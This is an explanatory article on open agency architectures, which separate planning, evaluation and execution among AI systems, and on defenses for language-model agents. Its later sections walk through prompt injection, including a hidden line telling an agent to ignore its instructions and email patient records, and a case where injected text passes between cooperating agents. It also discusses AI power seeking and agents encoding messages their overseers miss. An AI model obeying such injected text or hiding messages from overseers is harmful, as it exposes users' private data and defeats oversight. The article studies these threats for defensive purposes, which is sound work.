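# Open agency architectures: AI systems that separate making, judging and carrying out plans

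## What is an open agency, and how does it differ from a single AI agent?

An open agency is an arrangement that assigns writing, judging and carrying out plans to different AI systems and people. Some systems write candidate plans, and other systems and people criticise and compare them. People choose one, and further systems carry out the approved steps within set limits of time, money and access. An open agency is usually contrasted with a unitary agent, a single AI system that forms its own plan and acts on it until it reaches its goal.

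Eric Drexler, a researcher at the University of Oxford, set out the idea in *The Open Agency Model* (2023), a short post on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of AI safety. The idea grew out of his 2019 report on advanced AI as a collection of services. Drexler argued that people who worry about losing control of AI had mostly pictured one dominant agent, and that their remedies also tended to rely on one, which would share human aims and be strong enough to suppress every rival that did not. He thinks capable AI can do large jobs without a dominant agent of either kind.

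The word "agency" can mislead because it has several senses. The working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), for example, uses "agency" for a kind of process and "agent" for a system. Drexler's use is closer to "travel agency", an organisation that gets things done through parties in different positions. He uses "open" as the opposite of "opaque", which is how he describes unitary agents.

Drexler compares the two on four counts.

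| | Unitary agent | Open agency |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Lie inside the agent, and by default include gaining power | Come from people, as prompts to several different AI models |
| Plans | Lie inside the agent, perhaps unreadable and in effect secret | Exist in writing; people select among them with the help of independent evaluators |
| Actions | The agent performs them, perhaps against opposition | Several task-specific agents perform them in small increments |
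| Control | People face a powerful and possibly deceptive agent | Independent monitoring and evaluation guide changes to the plan |

The middle column partly describes a bad case, since a single agent could print its plan and wait for permission. One commenter under Drexler's post called the unitary agent a straw man, arguing that general AI systems will probably consist of several components anyway. It would be fairer to treat the columns as two ends of a scale and ask how much of a real system's goals, plans and control lies outside the part that acts, where people can inspect and change them.

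### A hospital moves its records

Suppose a hospital has 48 hours and £200,000 to move its patient records to a new computer system. The managers first write down what must be true at the end (every record is in the new system and none has been altered) and what must stay true throughout (doctors can look up allergies and current medicines at any hour). They give this text, the deadline and the budget to four AI systems.

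Each of these proposers returns a plan of about twelve steps, with costs and times. The first plan copies everything in one night, for £90,000. The second moves one ward after another. The third runs the old and new systems side by side for the full 48 hours and costs £190,000. The fourth resembles the second but starts with the outpatient clinics, where a fault would do the least harm.

The evaluators, who may be AI systems or people, then assess the plans but carry nothing out. One checks the arithmetic and the timetable. Another looks for ways a patient could be harmed, and finds that the cheapest plan deletes the old database at step nine, before comparing the old and new records at step ten. A third points out that the side-by-side plan leaves £10,000 for unforeseen costs.

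The managers read the plans and the criticisms and choose the fourth plan, but change it to keep the old database in place for a month. Work stops at this point, called the approval gate, until the managers sign the plan.

Executors then carry out the steps. The one that copies the clinic records can read the old database and write to the new one, but it cannot delete anything, spend money or start the next step. When it finishes, the plan calls for a checkpoint, where someone compares the results with those the plan specified. If the comparison shows that 600 of 40,000 records have lost their allergy field, work halts and the proposers rewrite the remaining steps, which is called replanning. The evaluators review the new version, and the managers accept or refuse it as they did the first.

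A unitary agent might do this job well. It might even trace the allergy fault faster, because the system that copied the records would also hold the reasons for copying them that way. But if its plan contained a step nine like the one above, the managers could easily learn of it only after the deletion. This could happen without any malice, because nobody else would have read the plan and had the chance to object.

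### Four safety problems, restated

Drexler argues that four standard problems of AI safety look different once the roles come apart.

Corrigibility is a system's readiness to let people correct it, change its goals or switch it off. The classic worry is that an agent with a goal has a reason to resist any change to that goal, since the changed agent would no longer pursue it. In an open agency, the goal is a text supplied with each request, and managers who find that they can allow 72 hours send a new one. Drexler went further in his January 2025 essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, arguing that sensible plans always include plans for revising them, so corrigibility is "inherent, not a challenge". That doesn't seem to follow, since human organisations also make plans for revising their plans, and some of them are still very hard to redirect.

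Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand what a system is doing and why. If a neural network forms a plan internally, the plan exists as patterns of numbers that nobody can simply read. A proposer in an open agency has to pass its plan to a different system, so the plan has to exist outside the proposer in a form that calls for definite actions. However, Drexler notes in a footnote that only the executors must be able to interpret the plan; people may be able to, "with caveats".

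The third problem is power seeking. Money, access and influence help with almost any goal, so an agent may want them whatever it is ultimately after. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, builds on this point to argue that highly intelligent agents with problematic objectives would plausibly have reasons to seek power over humans as a means. Drexler answers that the danger comes from open-ended goals, and that an open agency hands out bounded tasks with deadlines and budgets. In his recent essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he adds that the best performance on such tasks uses the fewest resources. A commenter under *How and Why to Read Drexler on AI*, a guide to his work, called this flatly false, since a salesman wants to sell as many goods as possible. The two have different kinds of task in mind. Moving the hospital's records is a task that can be finished,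 so it is better to do it with fewer resources, whereas a system told to raise the hospital's income is never finished and gains from every extra resource.

So the protection depends on how people word the task. It depends less on the separation of roles than Drexler's comparison suggests, because an engineer can also give a unitary agent a deadline and a budget. With separate roles, though, another party controls the budget and can see when the agent asks for more.

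Alignment, the fourth problem, means getting an AI system to do what people intend. With one dominant agent, people may have only one chance to set its goal correctly. In an open agency, people continue to direct many systems and can catch a mistake in one plan or step before the next. This chance to catch mistakes is central to the safety case. Drexler assumes only that the systems usually do approximately what people want, and argues that separate roles, small steps and visible plans make their failures less catastrophic.

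He concedes that dangerous agents may still emerge, on their own or under human direction, and that defending against them may take human coordination that is hard to achieve. He does not claim that an open agency would stop anyone else from building such an agent.

### Why Drexler expects the pattern to work

Drexler's first reason is that current AI models can produce many outputs for people to choose from. A large language model, a system trained to predict text, gives different outputs for the same prompt when the random starting numbers differ. People keep the one they like and discard the rest. Drexler sees planning as the same kind of work, in which people ask for many plans and keep one. In the hospital example, three of the four plans were discarded and affected no patients.

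Part of this reason is out of date. In early 2023 Drexler could write that language models were not agents that seek goals, though he knew of exceptions. *Role Architectures*, his follow-up of March 2023, says that the models can readily act out deceptive or power-seeking characters from their training text, and that further training on human ratings could give them strong preferences of their own. Since then the industry has turned to agents. *Agency in Humans and AI* cites a survey by IBM and Morning Consult in which 99% of 1,000 developers of enterprise AI were exploring or developing them. The argument doesn't need the old premise, though, because a plan that nobody selects has no effect, whatever system wrote it, as long as that system cannot act by itself. But a proposer with aims of its own could still slant every plan it offers, and then rejecting most of them would help very little.

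The other reason is that large undertakings are already organized this way. Planning teams draw up alternatives, decision-makers choose, operating units work within budgets, and monitors report trouble. Nobody involved understands the whole, yet in the words of *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, "human-built spacecraft reach the Moon". Drexler's examples in the 2023 post are building a factory, deploying a communication system and developing a drug. Such jobs need many skills over a long time, and people want to know who is responsible for what. He says that merging planning, decisions, work and auditing into one opaque process would have serious drawbacks and would not really make things simpler.

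He grants that single agents are fine for narrow tasks with fast decisions, such as playing a board game or driving a car. One person does each of these alone, and braking leaves no time for a group to decide.

### One model in every role

The proposers, evaluators and executors need not be different AI systems. Drexler stresses that he is describing roles and the relations between them, and that very capable models could fill any or all of the roles. The hospital's four proposers, its evaluators and its executors might all be copies of one model with different instructions. Their permissions would still keep the roles separate, because the copy that writes plans has no access to the database and the one with access cannot approve anything.

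*Role Architectures* argues that even if one model can do everything, there is little reason to give up the transparency of separate roles, because the same model can help to design the structure and fill every role in it. Adding a role may take only a new prompt, and a cross-check uses computing time where a human organisation would pay a salary. Machine-learning researchers might object that simple, general methods have repeatedly beaten elaborate hand-built ones, a pattern they call the "bitter lesson". Drexler replies that the lesson applies to how people build and train models, not to how they organise the work that a finished model does.

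Drexler adds two conditions. The first is that the systems should work in episodes, with each task starting from the same fixed model and no memory of the last one. Writing a long-term plan can be a short task of this kind. Some work needs lasting memory, and there Drexler wants the stored material to be readable, so that people can audit where it came from and what the systems use it for. He admits that this may be hard to achieve. The second condition is that people choose between plans, though AI systems may explain and compare the plans as much as people like.

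### The later version, and a similar name

In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, which draws together twenty-seven articles from his series *AI Prospects*, Drexler calls the pattern "agency architectures". The roles are the same as before, but monitoring is more prominent. The January 2025 essay had already added overseeing a plan's budget and milestones as a fourth task, beside proposing, choosing and executing. The bigger change is that he claims more. The 2023 post offered a way to get safer results from imperfect systems. He now holds that the pattern "scales freely to superintelligent-level capabilities in every role", and that trust comes from the structure, without any guarantee that each component is reliable.

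The essay asserts this more than it argues for it. Most of the reasoning is in the earlier pieces, including Drexler's case that separate AI systems need not collude. He notes at the end of the essay that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, identified and summarised the core of the series, and that he steered and edited the result. Several readers in the discussion of *How and Why to Read Drexler on AI* found the essay vague. That guide advises against taking his work as a forecast or a blueprint, because he aims to show what people could build.

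A commenter under the 2023 post asked what an open agency adds to giving an organisation some AI tools, which is happening anyway. It perhaps adds little for today's systems. Drexler says that people often use AI in this way already, for example in travel planning, where the bounded task is making the reservations. He adds the claim that the arrangement keeps working, and keeps people in charge, as the AI systems become far more capable than the people.

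David "davidad" Dalrymple used the similar name "Open Agency Architecture" for a more specific proposal, which he published two months before Drexler's post. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* proposes planning with an explicit mathematical model of the world, with formal proofs about the result. Dalrymple no longer uses the phrase as a proper name, but LessWrong's *Open Agency Architecture* page still does and credits the proposal to both him and Drexler.

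### What the safety claim takes for granted

Drexler's case rests on four claims about the world, and the model itself does not establish any of them.

In an open agency, people are meant to be able to read the plans, but a readable plan can still be hard to understand. A step such as "run the migration script" is easy to read, but managers can't learn from it what the script does. In the comments on *Role Architectures*, a reader worried that AI systems talking to each other in human language would start to encode messages that people don't notice, and that more training would make this worse. Drexler agreed that ordinary words do not guarantee understanding. He would let proposers exchange messages that no human can follow while they work, provided that the finished plan names concrete actions and that evaluators favour plans whose explanations hold up under scrutiny.

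The evaluators also have to be independent of the proposers and of one another. Drexler asks for diverse critics but also allows one model to fill every role, which makes that independence harder to achieve. Suppose the old hospital system keeps some allergies in a free-text notes field, and the model does not know that such fields exist. All four plans will leave the notes behind, and an evaluator built on the same model will probably miss the error. Giving each role different instructions may remove some shared blind spots, but experiments are needed to find out how many.

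The tasks also have to be bounded as a whole, not only one by one. A commenter under the 2023 post pointed out that even if every agent is mostly aligned, there is enormous pressure towards a larger budget. Each request for another £20,000 can look reasonable to the person who reads it, but if people raise the limit whenever an executor reaches it, the limit does little to bound the tasks.

Finally, the managers who approve plans have to be able to tell a good plan from a bad one. For planners that outthink them, Drexler proposes AI advisers that compete to identify problems, which helps as long as the managers can tell which adviser is right. In the hospital example they could, because anyone can understand why a deletion shouldn't come before the check once an evaluator points it out. But if a planner is far better than its judges, its plans may have faults that the managers lack the expertise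 to see, even with two advisers explaining them.

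## What did earlier planning systems that worked with people achieve?

Decades before language models, engineers built software that helped write plans for people to approve. Much of this work was called mixed-initiative planning, in which either the person or the program may propose, change or question a plan. *Mixed-Initiative Systems for Collaborative Problem Solving* (Ferguson and Allen, 2007) defines "initiative" as the ability to direct what the group does, and the lead passes to whoever can solve the problem at hand. Either side might add a step the plan still needs, or a constraint that settles a conflict. A telephone menu doesn't qualify because it controls the whole exchange.

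Mixed-initiative planning separates making and judging plans less strictly than an open agency does, because the person who approves the plan has usually helped to write it. This difference mattered a good deal in practice.

### Trains and a hurricane

James Allen, George Ferguson and their colleagues at the University of Rochester built a series of planning assistants called TRAINS in the 1990s. Ferguson reports in a talk that the group began by recording 98 conversations in which 34 speakers worked through 20 planning tasks, and then simplified both the language and the problem-solving until a computer could take one of the roles.

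*Robust Understanding in a Dialogue System* (Allen, Miller and colleagues, 1996) describes TRAINS-95. The user sees a map of cities and trains, receives a list of cities that need a train, and talks to the program to find the most efficient routes. The researchers made the route planner weak on purpose. It could not find a route longer than four hops unless the user named a city on the way, and it picked at random among the routes it did find. The user and the program therefore had to work together to make a good plan.

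In one session a user asked for a train from Detroit to Washington, and the program asked which way it should go. The user chose Toledo and Pittsburgh. The program drew the route and warned that delays on it would add five hours. The user answered, "No, let's take the train from Detroit to Washington via Cincinnati", but the speech recogniser turned "no" into "now" and dropped "Cincinnati". The program had already sent the Detroit train, so it treated the sentence as a correction and drew a route around the delays, which the user accepted. The designers had chosen to have the program guess and let the user correct it, rather than keep asking questions.

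Sixteen computer science students who had never seen the program took part in the test. After a 2.4-minute tutorial, each student did five tasks, some by speech and some by keyboard. Speech took 68% of the time that typing took and gave plans of similar quality, although the recogniser got about 30% of the words wrong. Seven of the 80 attempts failed, all of them by speech. In three, the student misread what the program had done and stopped too early. In the other four, the program took a student's rejection of a poor route as acceptance and then added the student's attempted improvements to the end of it, so the train ran past its destination. The planner worked as designed in these four cases, and the failure was in the approval gate.

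The experiment compared speech with typing, so it can't show whether people plan better with such an assistant than without one. Ferguson, Allen and Miller reported that more than 100 people had used the system by 1996. They also wrote that traditional planning technology played no major role in it and that it was hard to see how it could.

The successor, TRIPS (The Rochester Interactive Planning System), was built for a harder task. *The Pacifica Domain* (Ferguson and Allen, 2000) describes a scenario in which a hurricane is approaching an invented island and a manager has to evacuate its people by truck and helicopter, within limits of time, cost and weather. The researchers could add people or change the roads until TRIPS could not solve the problem alone. They judged plans by time taken and constraints broken, but the scenario description includes no measured gain over a manager working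 alone.

By 2007 Ferguson and Allen thought that planning should not be built in isolation. Somebody has to carry out the plan and repair it when events go differently. Ferguson and Allen found it very difficult even to construct realistic plans with users unless the system also took into account how people would use them. An open agency therefore needs a good way for the executor to report back to the proposer.

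### Planning a rover's day on Mars

NASA landed two rovers, Spirit and Opportunity, on Mars in January 2004. Its staff on Earth used MAPGEN to write each rover a new plan for every Martian day, or sol, which lasts about 24 hours and 40 minutes. Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues, who built the software, explain in *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN* that the staff had 19.5 hours to study the data from the previous sol, agree on what to observe, write the plan and turn it into commands. The scientists asked for more observations than the rover could make, so that no power or time would go to waste.

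A specialist called the Tactical Activity Planner then used MAPGEN to fit as many requests as possible into a plan that obeyed the flight rules, the mission's rules for operating the rover safely. The specialist presented the plan at an approval meeting, where scientists and engineers criticised it and usually accepted it with small changes. The team wrote and validated the commands and sent them to the rover only after this meeting. So the rover mission already had something close to a full open agency, with a person and a program sharing the role of proposer.

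MAPGEN combined an existing plan editor, which could flag a broken rule but could not help to fix it, with a reasoning engine called EUROPA. The engine treated the start and end of every activity as variables, and most rules as limits on the gap between two of them:

*a* ≤ *t*₂ − *t*₁ ≤ *b*

Suppose the scientists want three pictures of the sky, at least 30 minutes apart, with the first no earlier than 10:00 and the last no later than 12:00. The engine calculates that the second picture must be taken between 10:30 and 11:30. If the specialist moves the first picture to 10:45, the second must be taken between 11:15 and 11:30. Each remaining time belongs to at least one schedule that meets all the requirements, and a standard algorithm finds these ranges quickly. When the specialist dragged an activity along the timeline, MAPGEN stopped it at the edge of its permitted range and shifted any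 activities that depended on it.

Some rules don't fit this form. For example, the rover must not move its arm while driving, but either may come first. The planner chose an order and enforced it like any other limit, and the specialist could briefly suspend that choice to swap the two. People could also add or delete the scientists' constraints and move activities from the plan to a list for later. They could not keep a plan in MAPGEN that broke a rule, even temporarily, though they sometimes wanted to.

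The software offered three degrees of automation. "Plan all" built the whole plan, "plan selected goals" added the requests the user picked to the plan so far, and "place selected goals" put one activity as close as possible to a time the user suggested. Plan all came close to scheduling the largest possible number of observations, but the specialists rarely used it. They found its plans hard to explain at the approval meeting, and the plans often did badly on things nobody had managed to encode, such as which observations the scientists would least mind losing. Adding a few requests at a time gave much the same result in the end, but the specialists understood the plan because they had watched it being built.

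I think this is good evidence for approval gates, but it fits less well with some versions of open agency. Because the specialists had to defend the plan in a meeting, they rejected plans they couldn't understand, which is what a gate is for. But the hospital managers receive four finished plans of twelve steps each, which is closer to "plan all" than to the way the specialists liked to work. The managers might do better to approve the move ward by ward.

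When MAPGEN could not fit an activity in, its explanation was even harder to follow than its plans. It could list the constraints that clashed, but during planning this list could run to hundreds, and only the developers used it, to find bugs. Bresina and colleagues call the need for better explanations the clearest lesson of the project, and were working on summaries about a tenth as long. Users also had no proper way to state a preference. A scientist could require a reading between 10:00 and 15:00 but could not ask for it as near to noon as possible.

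MAPGEN is usually reported to have increased the mission's science by 20% to 40%. SpaceNews and SpaceDaily both attribute this figure to mission staff, as relayed by Kanna Rajan, one of the developers, and his team. Because it is the users' own estimate, passed on by the developers, it deserves less weight than a comparison of plans made with and without the software. MAPGEN's later use and influence are better evidence. Mission staff were still using it more than two years after the landings, and *Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Mission Operations* (Bresina, 2007) reports that its lessons shaped the planning system for the next rover mission.

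### Levels and stages of automation

MAPGEN's three commands cover a small part of a ten-level scale of automation that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed in 1978. At level 1 the person does everything. The computer lists the options at level 2, narrows them to a few at level 3 and recommends one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person objects in time. At levels 7 to 9 it acts first, then tells the person every time at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if it is set to do so at level 9. At level 10 it acts alone.

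*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the work into four stages, each of which designers can automate to a different degree. A single scale of automation leaves out these differences and suggests that more automation always means less human control. The four stages correspond fairly well to the roles in an open agency.

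| Stage | Role in an open agency | On the rover mission |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | No separate role | The rover sends back data from the previous sol |
| Analysing it | Evaluators work out what each plan would lead to | MAPGEN computes permitted times; staff criticise the plan |
| Selecting a decision | Proposers supply options; people choose at the approval gate | The specialist builds the plan with MAPGEN; the meeting accepts it |
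| Implementing it | Executors carry out the approved steps | The rover's computer runs the commands |

An open agency can therefore automate much of the analysis and execution while people still make the decision. The missing role in the first row is a weakness because an incomplete inventory of the hospital's old database would mislead every proposer and evaluator.

Parasuraman and his co-authors also warn that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. A manager who used to write plans and now only approves them may, for lack of practice, become worse at spotting bad ones.

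### Doctors and their alerts

Hospitals have tested one part of this arrangement on a very large scale. When a doctor orders a drug, clinical decision support software evaluates the order and may show an alert, for example that the drug interacts with another one. The same doctor then decides whether to change the order or override the alert.

Doctors override most alerts in many of the settings that researchers have studied. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) systematically reviewed the subject in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* because so many studies had reported frequent overrides. A later review, *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (2025), cites override rates of 49% to 96% for drug-interaction alerts across health systems, with a median of 87%. Rates in single studies vary with the type of alert. Doctors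 overrode 78.2% of outpatient warnings about drugs that can harm the kidneys in *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (2014), and 59.6% of 1,243 blood pressure alerts in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025).

An override can be the right decision, so Poly and her co-authors looked at whether overrides were appropriate as well as how often they happened. In the blood-pressure study, doctors most often explained an override by saying they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. Others wrote that the patient could not tolerate the drug, that another doctor was responsible, or that the alert was wrong.

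The larger cause is that most alerts don't matter. One medical centre in the 2025 review showed its staff an average of 48 alerts per admission, and 92% of them were clinically insignificant. A doctor who dismissed every alert would miss about four per admission that counted. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it. The new version showed 75% fewer alerts, and staff accepted it more readily. False alarms also seem to cause what clinicians call alert fatigue, in which doctors override alerts out of habit and dismiss true ones too, as *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) argues.

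*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) found that each additional alert made an override more likely, perhaps because the software also flagged repeat prescriptions of painkillers that patients already took without trouble. Designers have tried ranking alerts by severity, requiring a reason for overriding serious ones, and suppressing those that a doctor habitually ignores. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) reports that each approach has looked workable in single hospitals.

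The software can still be useful. The 2026 allergy study also cites reductions in medication errors of up to 81% among inpatients. Similarly, if an open agency's evaluators raise 48 objections to a twelve-step plan and 44 are trivial, the managers may well overlook the one warning that the plan deletes the old database too early.

### Which conditions carry over to language models

The systems that worked had a small set of possible actions. TRAINS-95 could move trains between cities on a map, and MAPGEN could schedule activities that engineers had defined in advance. A language model can put almost anything in a plan, including a script it has just written. An engineer can restore the limit by giving the executor only a few operations, but then the proposers have to write plans that use only those.

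Explicit constraints carry over only partly to planning with language models. MAPGEN's engine checked every change against every timing rule it held, whereas a language model that reads "keep allergies available at all hours" may still write a plan that breaks the rule. Separate software can check the rules that people manage to state formally. Language models have an advantage with the rest, because a scientist can tell one that noon would be best. They can also explain a plan in ordinary sentences, which MAPGEN could not, but the explanation may not give the real reason for a step. MAPGEN's lists were unreadable, but they did contain the constraints that had clashed.

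Whether a planning system's users are experts depends on who buys it. The rover specialists were trained and had to defend each plan in front of colleagues. The students who used TRAINS-95 needed no expertise, because anyone can see on a map whether a train has reached Milwaukee. A hospital manager who approves a database migration has neither the expertise nor such an easy way to check the result, unless the hospital involves a database engineer.

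Time to judge plans is the condition that language models could most easily improve. The rover team was always in a hurry, but it had a daily meeting for judging the plan, while a doctor sees an alert in the middle of writing a prescription. If proposers can draft four plans in a few minutes, the managers can spend the hours they save on reading them. With a 48-hour deadline, though, they will be tempted to start the move sooner instead.

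## How do today's language-model agents separate planning from execution?

Many language-model agents start work without a complete plan, unlike the rover team, which approved a whole day's plan before the rover moved. These agents run in a loop called ReAct, short for "reason and act". The model writes a thought about what to do next, calls a tool such as a search engine or a database, reads the result and writes its next thought. Because each thought depends on everything the model has read so far, the agent can adapt to surprises, but nobody can review a complete plan beforehand.

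The plan-then-execute design splits this loop between a planner, which turns the request into a complete list of steps before any tool runs, and an executor, which works through the list. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) explains that the executor can be a few lines of ordinary code, a small and cheap model, or another ReAct loop that handles a single step. It also describes an optional verifier, a person or program that inspects the plan before the executor starts. A design with a verifier comes close to an open agency with an approval gate.

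### One hostile line

Suppose the hospital gives an agent a small part of its migration. The agent has to find the allergies in the free-text notes in the clinic records, enter them in the new system and email a summary to the clinic manager. One patient's notes include a letter from outside with a hidden line telling the agent to ignore its instructions and email the full patient list to a stranger. This attack, called a prompt injection, can work because a language model receives instructions and data as the same kind of text, with no reliable way to tell them apart.

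| | Interleaved loop | Plan-then-execute |
|---|---|---|
| Before reading | The model decides only to open the notes | The planner lists four steps: read the notes, extract the allergies, enter them, email the manager |
| Reading the notes | The hostile line joins the text from which the model chooses its next action | The hostile line joins the data for the extraction step, and the planner never sees it |
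| Next action | The model may email the patient list | The executor extracts the allergies, because the plan puts that next |
| Worst outcome | Anything the agent's tools allow | Harm done through the four planned steps |

The worst outcome in the right-hand column can still be serious, because a false "no known allergies" in the new system could kill a patient. But the attacker can act only through steps that the planner chose, and none of those steps sends the patient list to a stranger.

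### ReWOO and the cost of re-reading

*ReWOO* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an early version of the design, separates planning from execution to reduce the number of tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes and its provider charges for. Its planner writes all the steps at once and uses placeholders for results that don't exist yet. One step might store a search result as E1, and the next might ask who directed the film described in E1. Workers run the steps and fill in the placeholders. A solver then reads the plan with its results and writes the answer.

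ReAct is expensive because the model keeps no memory between calls, so every call has to repeat the instructions, the examples and all earlier thoughts and results. Suppose the fixed text takes *F* tokens, each step adds *r* tokens and the agent makes *k* calls. ReAct then reads about

*kF* + *r* · *k*(*k* − 1)/2

tokens, and the second part grows with the square of the number of calls. ReWOO calls its main model twice, once to plan and once to answer, and reads about 2*F* + *kr*. With *F* = 1,000, *r* = 200 and *k* = 10, ReAct reads 19,000 tokens and ReWOO 4,000.

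Xu and colleagues tested both designs with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI has since replaced. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, ReWOO answered 42.4% correctly using 1,986 tokens per question, while ReAct answered 40.8% correctly using 9,795. ReWOO was also slightly more accurate on the other five public benchmarks. When the researchers made every tool return "No evidence found", accuracy on HotpotQA fell to zero for ReAct and about 13% for ReWOO.

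The ReWOO planner finishes before any outside text arrives, so the design also resists prompt injection, although it was designed for efficiency. NVIDIA's product documentation, *ReWOO Agent*, describes a ready-made version with replaceable prompts for the planner and solver, and gives lower token use and better performance as the reasons for separating the phases. Del Rosario and colleagues provide working code for three leading agent frameworks, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, and emphasize security more.

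### Six ways to restrict an agent

Companies also try to train models to ignore hostile instructions. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that this training can reliably protect a general-purpose agent, at least with current kinds of language model. They instead propose six design patterns that restrict the agent so that, once it has read untrusted text, that text cannot trigger an action with harmful side effects.

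| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads outside data | Change the contents of a planned call |
| Map-reduce | A separate copy of the model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
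| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools; another, without tools, reads untrusted text | Corrupt the second model's output |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and other models | Corrupt the values that pass through the program |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence the actions taken before the deletion |

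Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate plan-then-execute with an assistant that has to send today's schedule to the user's boss. It first plans both steps, reading the calendar and then writing to the boss's address. A hostile calendar entry can change what the email says but can't make the assistant send a second one. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues work through ten applications, from a customer-service chatbot to a software engineering agent, and use plan-then-execute in three. Their design patterns, of which plan-then-execute is one, make some useful agents safer but don't make every agent safe.

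### CaMeL: a program as the plan

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), combines the dual-LLM and code-then-execute patterns. A privileged model sees the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes a program in the language Python. For the allergy task, the program might be:

```
notes = read_notes("outpatients")
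allergies = quarantined_model("List each patient's allergies", notes)
enter_allergies(allergies)
send_email(clinic_manager, allergies)
```

An ordinary software interpreter runs the program line by line. The quarantined model reads the notes but has no tools, so the hostile line can affect only the text that model returns. The privileged model refers to the notes by name and never sees their contents.

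The interpreter also records where each value came from and who may read it. Anything computed from the notes inherits their record. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the arguments against policies that engineers have written for that tool. These checks can stop attacks that a fixed plan alone would miss. For example, if the program had to look up the manager's address in a document and an attacker had replaced that address, the program would follow the same steps but send the email to the attacker. With a suitable policy, the interpreter would block the email because its recipient has no right to read patient data.

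*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), a survey of attacks on groups of AI agents, reports that CaMeL eliminated nearly all the prompt injections in AgentDojo and kept task performance comparable. AgentDojo is a benchmark of simulated office, messaging, banking and travel tasks.

Newer tests show a larger drop in task success. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) divided AgentDojo's tools among two to four specialised agents, put a coordinating agent in charge and ran 949 attacks against each of five models. They set no security policies, so they tested only the separation of planning from data. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when each agent used it. The team also ran 112 more realistic tasks, in industrial maintenance, from another benchmark, AssetOpsBench. There, CaMeL lowered task success by 21.6 percentage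 points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. One of CaMeL's designers is a co-author, so the team had little reason to exaggerate the drop.

Older models got almost all of the benefit. CaMeL cut attack success from 36.1% to 0.5% for GPT-4.1 and from 24.6% to 0.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks and Claude Fable 5 resisted all but 1.5%. On these tests, CaMeL has noticeable drawbacks for the strongest models and adds very little protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that such models are immune, because attackers who adapted their methods had some success against every frontier model in a large public competition. The better argument for CaMeL is that its restriction applies whether or not the model has seen a similar attack before.

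### When one agent instructs another

The remaining 0.2% matters more for open agencies than its size suggests, because every successful attack on the CaMeL agents passed from one agent to another. In one demonstration, a user asked a coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of job applicants. A database agent fetched the records, which contained a hostile instruction to email them to an outside address. The coordinator's program never acted on the instruction, but it pasted the summary into its request to a third agent, which handled messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its trusted user, and its planner added a step that emailed the data to the attacker.

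All three agents followed their own plans correctly. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering" and prove that in any hierarchy of two or more such agents with at least one untrusted source of data, some request will let that data shape a plan. The proof assumes only that users can ask an agent to pass one tool's result to another.

Their remedy gives each agent two separate inputs. One carries instructions, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's result. The other carries data, which the receiving planner can refer to but cannot read. This version stopped all the attacks and lowered task success on AssetOpsBench by another 3.2 points, or by 0.85 points for the two strongest models. An open agency needs something similar, because its proposers, evaluators and executors constantly pass text to one another. If an executor's report on the clinic records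 goes straight into the next proposer's instructions, any line it quotes from a patient's letter becomes part of those instructions.

### SPA: checking the whole plan first

CaMeL checks values while the program runs, so it may discover a forbidden step after carrying out part of the plan. SPA (Securing Persistent LLM Agents; Girrens and Wang, 2026) checks the whole plan before the first step. It replaces Python with a small planning language that has only six kinds of step. A plan can fetch a stored result, call a tool, query a quarantined model, show something to the user, choose between two branches, or repeat steps for each item in a list. The language allows no arithmetic or free-form code inside a step, so a checker can trace which values feed which actions.

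The checker gives each value a confidentiality level *C* and an integrity level *I*, which stands for how far the system trusts it. A value made from several others takes the highest confidentiality and the lowest integrity among them. Information may flow from a source *s* to a destination *d* only if

*C*(*s*) ≤ *C*(*d*) and *I*(*s*) ≥ *I*(*d*).

The first condition keeps secrets out of places with weaker protection, and the second keeps untrusted data out of actions that require trusted data. The checker also treats a step as untrusted if an untrusted value determines whether it runs.

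If the plan passes, an interpreter runs it and cannot add, remove or reorder steps. If the plan fails, the system stops rather than sending it back for repair, because a planner that kept revising an unsafe plan might eventually get a version accepted.

SPA also protects an agent's memory. Girrens and Wang describe an agent that stores an invoice on Monday and pays it on Tuesday. If the invoice contains a hostile instruction, a planner that reads it on Tuesday may follow that instruction. Under SPA, the planner sees only a description of the stored invoice, and the invoice keeps its original labels when the executor retrieves it.

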